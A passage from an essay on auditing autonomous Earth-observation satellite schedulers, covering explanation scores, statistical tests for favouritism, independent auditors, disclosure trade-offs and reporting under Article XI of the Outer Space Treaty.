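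An engineer who trusted these explanations might switch off a healthy wheel. Knowing about the bias is still useful, because Capelli and colleagues trace it to the network itself, and the network's excellent detection results did not reveal it. But the method runs only after an alarm, so it can't explain a fault that the network missed.

Applying the method to clouds raises another problem, because the scores always add up to 1 across categories that engineers chose in advance. If the categories were "thick cloud", "thin cloud" and "snow", the method would have to divide a plume of smoke among those three, and the explanation might still look confident.

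### The Glass Box score

The explanation score that Barma and colleagues designed for Glass Box is much simpler, but it is always 1 for an approved action. The formula is

$$E = \sum_i w_i\, c_i, \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

Here *cᵢ* is 1 if the action passes rule *i* and 0 if it fails, and *wᵢ* is the weight of that rule.

The action in the paper's worked example nevertheless scores 0.70. The power rule has a weight of 0.30 and the other five have 0.14 each. The proposed wildfire analysis fails only the power rule, which gives

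$$0.30 \times 0 + 5 \times 0.14 = 0.70$$

But Glass Box postponed this action instead of approving it. Once the action passes all six rules, it will score 1 like any other action.

An auditor can therefore learn more from the score of a rejected action, although the design attaches scores to approved ones. With these weights, 0.70 can only mean that the power rule failed alone. A score of 0.86 means that one of the other five rules failed, but an auditor cannot tell from it whether the problem was, for example, a high temperature or a likely collision.

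Barma and colleagues could improve the score by measuring how close an action came to each limit. In their example, the battery is at 31% and the limit is 20%, so the satellite has used most of its margin, which an operator would want to know. But even the improved score wouldn't let an operator work out why the scheduler chose the harbour over the ship, because none of the rules compares one request with another.

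### Checking many decisions for a pattern

Some unfairness is invisible in any single decision. Suppose an operator has declared that one region will receive 10% of its satellite's observations, and an auditor finds that it received 13% of the last 10,000. If each choice were independent, the standard error, which measures how far the share would typically stray by chance, would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{10{,}000}} = 0.003$$

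or 0.3 percentage points. The excess of 3 points is ten standard errors, which would practically never happen by chance. The auditor might conclude that somebody had secretly favoured the region.

The weather could produce the same result. Suppose 10% of requests are for this region, which has clear skies 80% of the time, compared with 60% elsewhere. If the satellite takes every image for which the sky is clear, the region's share will be

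$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.8}{0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.6} \approx 12.9\%$$

A northern region may also exceed its share simply because of the satellite's orbit. Most imaging satellites pass close to the poles, and their tracks are closer together at high latitudes, so a place at 60 degrees north gets about twice as many passes as one on the equator.

The choices are also linked. Once a satellite has turned towards a region, it makes sense to photograph several places there, and one request may cover dozens of neighbouring scenes. If observations come in groups of *m*, and *ρ* measures how similar the choices within a group are (0 for independent, 1 for identical), the standard error becomes

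$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\bigl(1+(m-1)\rho\bigr)}$$

For groups of 50, the same excess of 3 points looks very different:

| Similarity within a group | Standard error | Size of the excess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 points | 10 standard errors |
| 0.2 | 1.0 points | 3 standard errors |
| 1 | 2.1 points | 1.4 standard errors |

In the last row, the auditor has only 200 independent choices, so an excess of this size is unremarkable. An auditor who checks 100 regions should also expect about five to be more than two standard errors from their declared share by chance.

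A better comparison is with what the declared rules would have produced. The auditor can apply the declared weights to every opportunity in the log and calculate the region's share. If the result is 12.9%, the satellite's choices are consistent with the rules, but if it is 10%, the operator needs to explain the difference. This method accounts well for orbits and linked choices because they are the same in the rerun. It is less reliable for cloud, because a model that underestimates cloud over one region will make the same error in the rerun. The auditor should therefore compare the model's forecasts with images from weather satellites.

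An auditor with a copy of the scheduler can also run the same scenario twice, changing only the customer's name. If the schedule changes, the software treats the two customers differently, and neither weather nor orbits can be the reason. Such tests are not yet routine. *EOS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for satellite schedulers, suggests that future versions could measure consistency across similar scenarios and the auditability of scheduling records.

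Statistics are least useful for rare decisions. Suppose an operator promises to drop no more than 5% of distress calls and then drops three out of 20. This doesn't prove that it broke its promise, because an operator that drops exactly 5% on average would still drop three or more out of 20 about 8% of the time. It makes more sense to investigate each distress call.

### Who should audit

The operator should run all these tests itself, since it has the data and can fix any problems it finds. But its own tests don't make the satellite auditable, because an outsider still has to trust the operator's account of the results.

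Loring thinks outsiders will also struggle to audit these systems. Nobody can visit the hardware, so security assessments rely on remote analysis and the operator's assurances. She warns that a standard contract clause granting a right to audit is effectively unenforceable in orbit if it assumes physical access. Her recommendations include certification before launch and remote attestation, in which the computer proves what software it is running. Typically, a protected chip signs a fingerprint of the software with a secret key.

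Most of the tests described here use a copy of the software on the ground, so the lack of physical access to the satellite affects them less. However, the auditor can't easily establish that the copy matches the software in orbit. Remote attestation can confirm the match, provided that the operator can't extract the signing key from the satellite's security chip. The auditor could watch engineers install the chip before launch.

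The licensing state has the legal power to demand records and a duty to supervise, but it also has reasons not to investigate. If its regulator finds that a company's satellite broke an international rule, the state may be held responsible for the breach, and its own armed forces may be among the company's customers.

An independent body would have less at stake, particularly if operators paid into a common fund and didn't choose their own auditor. It would need people who understand both satellites and machine learning, and a state would have to give it the right to see the records. This seems to me the best arrangement for a commercial satellite, with the regulator stepping in if an operator refuses to cooperate.

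The state whose harbour was photographed has the strongest motive to investigate and the least access. It can use public tracking data to work out when the satellite passed overhead, but not where the camera pointed. It can't expect to see the log, because the log would show what everyone else had asked for, perhaps including the state's rivals. But it could ask the independent body yes-or-no questions, such as "Did the satellite follow its declared rules when it chose our harbour?" The body would have to limit the number of questions, because twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish about a million possibilities, and a patient government could use them to reconstruct a customer's request.

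### Disclosure and secrecy

The case for disclosure is that people can't challenge a decision they know nothing about. A rescue service whose request goes unmet can't tell whether the cause was bad weather or a low priority weight unless it can see the weight. Publication can also calm suspicion, as it might have done when Qimingxing 1 imaged Patna. An operator that expects others to read its rules also has a reason to write better ones.

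However, publishing a list of requests reveals what customers care about. It could show a mining company's competitors which valley it is watching, or an army's enemy which bridge it is watching. Even totals can reveal something, since a sudden rise in one region's share of requests suggests that somebody has become interested in it. If the priority weights are also published and customers know that floods outrank crops, some will describe a wet field as a flood to get higher priority.

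These objections apply much more to individual requests than to general rules. An operator can publish, without naming any customer, that distress calls come first, who may file them and how often its satellite failed to serve them. It can reduce the risk of abuse by restricting who may file emergency requests, as in the mandate described earlier.

An auditor can check individual decisions confidentially, without seeing all of them. If the operator has falsified 1% of its log, replaying 300 entries chosen at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry, assuming that replaying a false entry always exposes it. On a satellite that makes 5,000 decisions a day, those 300 entries are 6% of one day's log. The auditor has to pick the entries after the operator has committed to the log, so that the operator can't correct just the entries that will be checked. Cankaya designs his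 method for this kind of opponent, one who follows the rules only when cheating would probably be discovered.

Military satellites are much harder to audit. An armed force can let cleared inspectors from its own government replay a satellite's decisions, which may improve its discipline. A foreign government has little reason to trust those inspectors, and I doubt any audit could satisfy it without revealing what the satellite was looking for.

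### Article XI of the Outer Space Treaty

In Article XI of the Outer Space Treaty, states already agree to inform the UN Secretary-General, the public and scientists about the "nature, conduct, locations and results" of their space activities, as far as this is "feasible and practicable". The International Institute of Space Law (IISL) examined these words in *An Expert Legal Analysis of Article XI of the Outer Space Treaty* (2026), which it submitted to the UN's Legal Subcommittee. Unlike the institute's 2024 report on AI, this paper is an official document, and IISL says its board approved it. The chair of the UN working group that deals with Article XI advised the team that wrote it.

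The paper doesn't discuss AI, but its reading of the treaty could cover it. It takes "conduct" to mean how an activity works in practice, including its operator, supervising state, technical approach and relevant information on operational safety. A satellite's pre-set authority fits this description well. The paper takes "results" to include significant incidents, unexpected events relevant to safety, and lessons learnt. A collision-avoidance system's failure to move a satellite would clearly qualify. A dropped distress call is less certain to qualify, because it endangers people at sea and not the operation of the satellite.

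States have made little use of Article XI. IISL counts slightly more than sixty submissions that refer to it, although the treaty dates from 1967. The article sets no format, deadline or penalty, and IISL doesn't regard reporting under it as strictly mandatory. States rarely report military missions, and usually describe only the civilian side of missions that serve both purposes. The phrase "feasible and practicable" lets them leave out most of what an affected state would want to know.

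The UN is trying to make reporting easier. In April 2026, the chair of the working group reported general agreement on a draft template, which the group hopes to finalise at the next session, according to the transcript of the *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*. The group also called a searchable repository of submissions desirable. *First Ideas for a Template on Article XI Outer Space Treaty*, the chair's early version, issued by the UN space committee (COPUOS) in 2025, lets states choose which sections to fill in. It has fields for risk management and collision avoidance, but none for decisions that software makes by itself.

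A state could still use the free-text fields to describe the company in the example: "The satellite ranks requests without human approval. Distress calls from listed rescue services come first if the chance of a clear image is at least 0.2. The satellite may not change orbit without approval. Last year it received 41 distress calls and failed to observe three." This would not reveal any customer or target, but a rescue service would learn what to expect, and an auditor would have a published rule to test the log against.

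The state would need this information from the company, and the IISL recommends that states collect it through licensing. Secure World Foundation's *Statement to the Open-ended Working Group* (2026), delivered at UN talks on preventing an arms race in space, similarly suggests that Article XI could help states meet their duty of supervision. It adds that the UN would distribute the information, whereas people have to look for a notice on a national website. The foundation also proposes voluntary measures that would cover some military activity, such as registering military satellites promptly and announcing manoeuvres and close approaches in advance where possible.

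Article XI can't be the channel for the audit itself, because the UN's form has no place for cloud images, model weights or thousands of log entries, and the UN has no staff to replay them. The IISL suggests that companies might one day submit information directly, labelled to distinguish it from "verified" information submitted by a state. For onboard decisions, the word "verified" could mislead, because it would show that a government had passed on the company's statement, but not that anyone had tested whether the satellite followed it.
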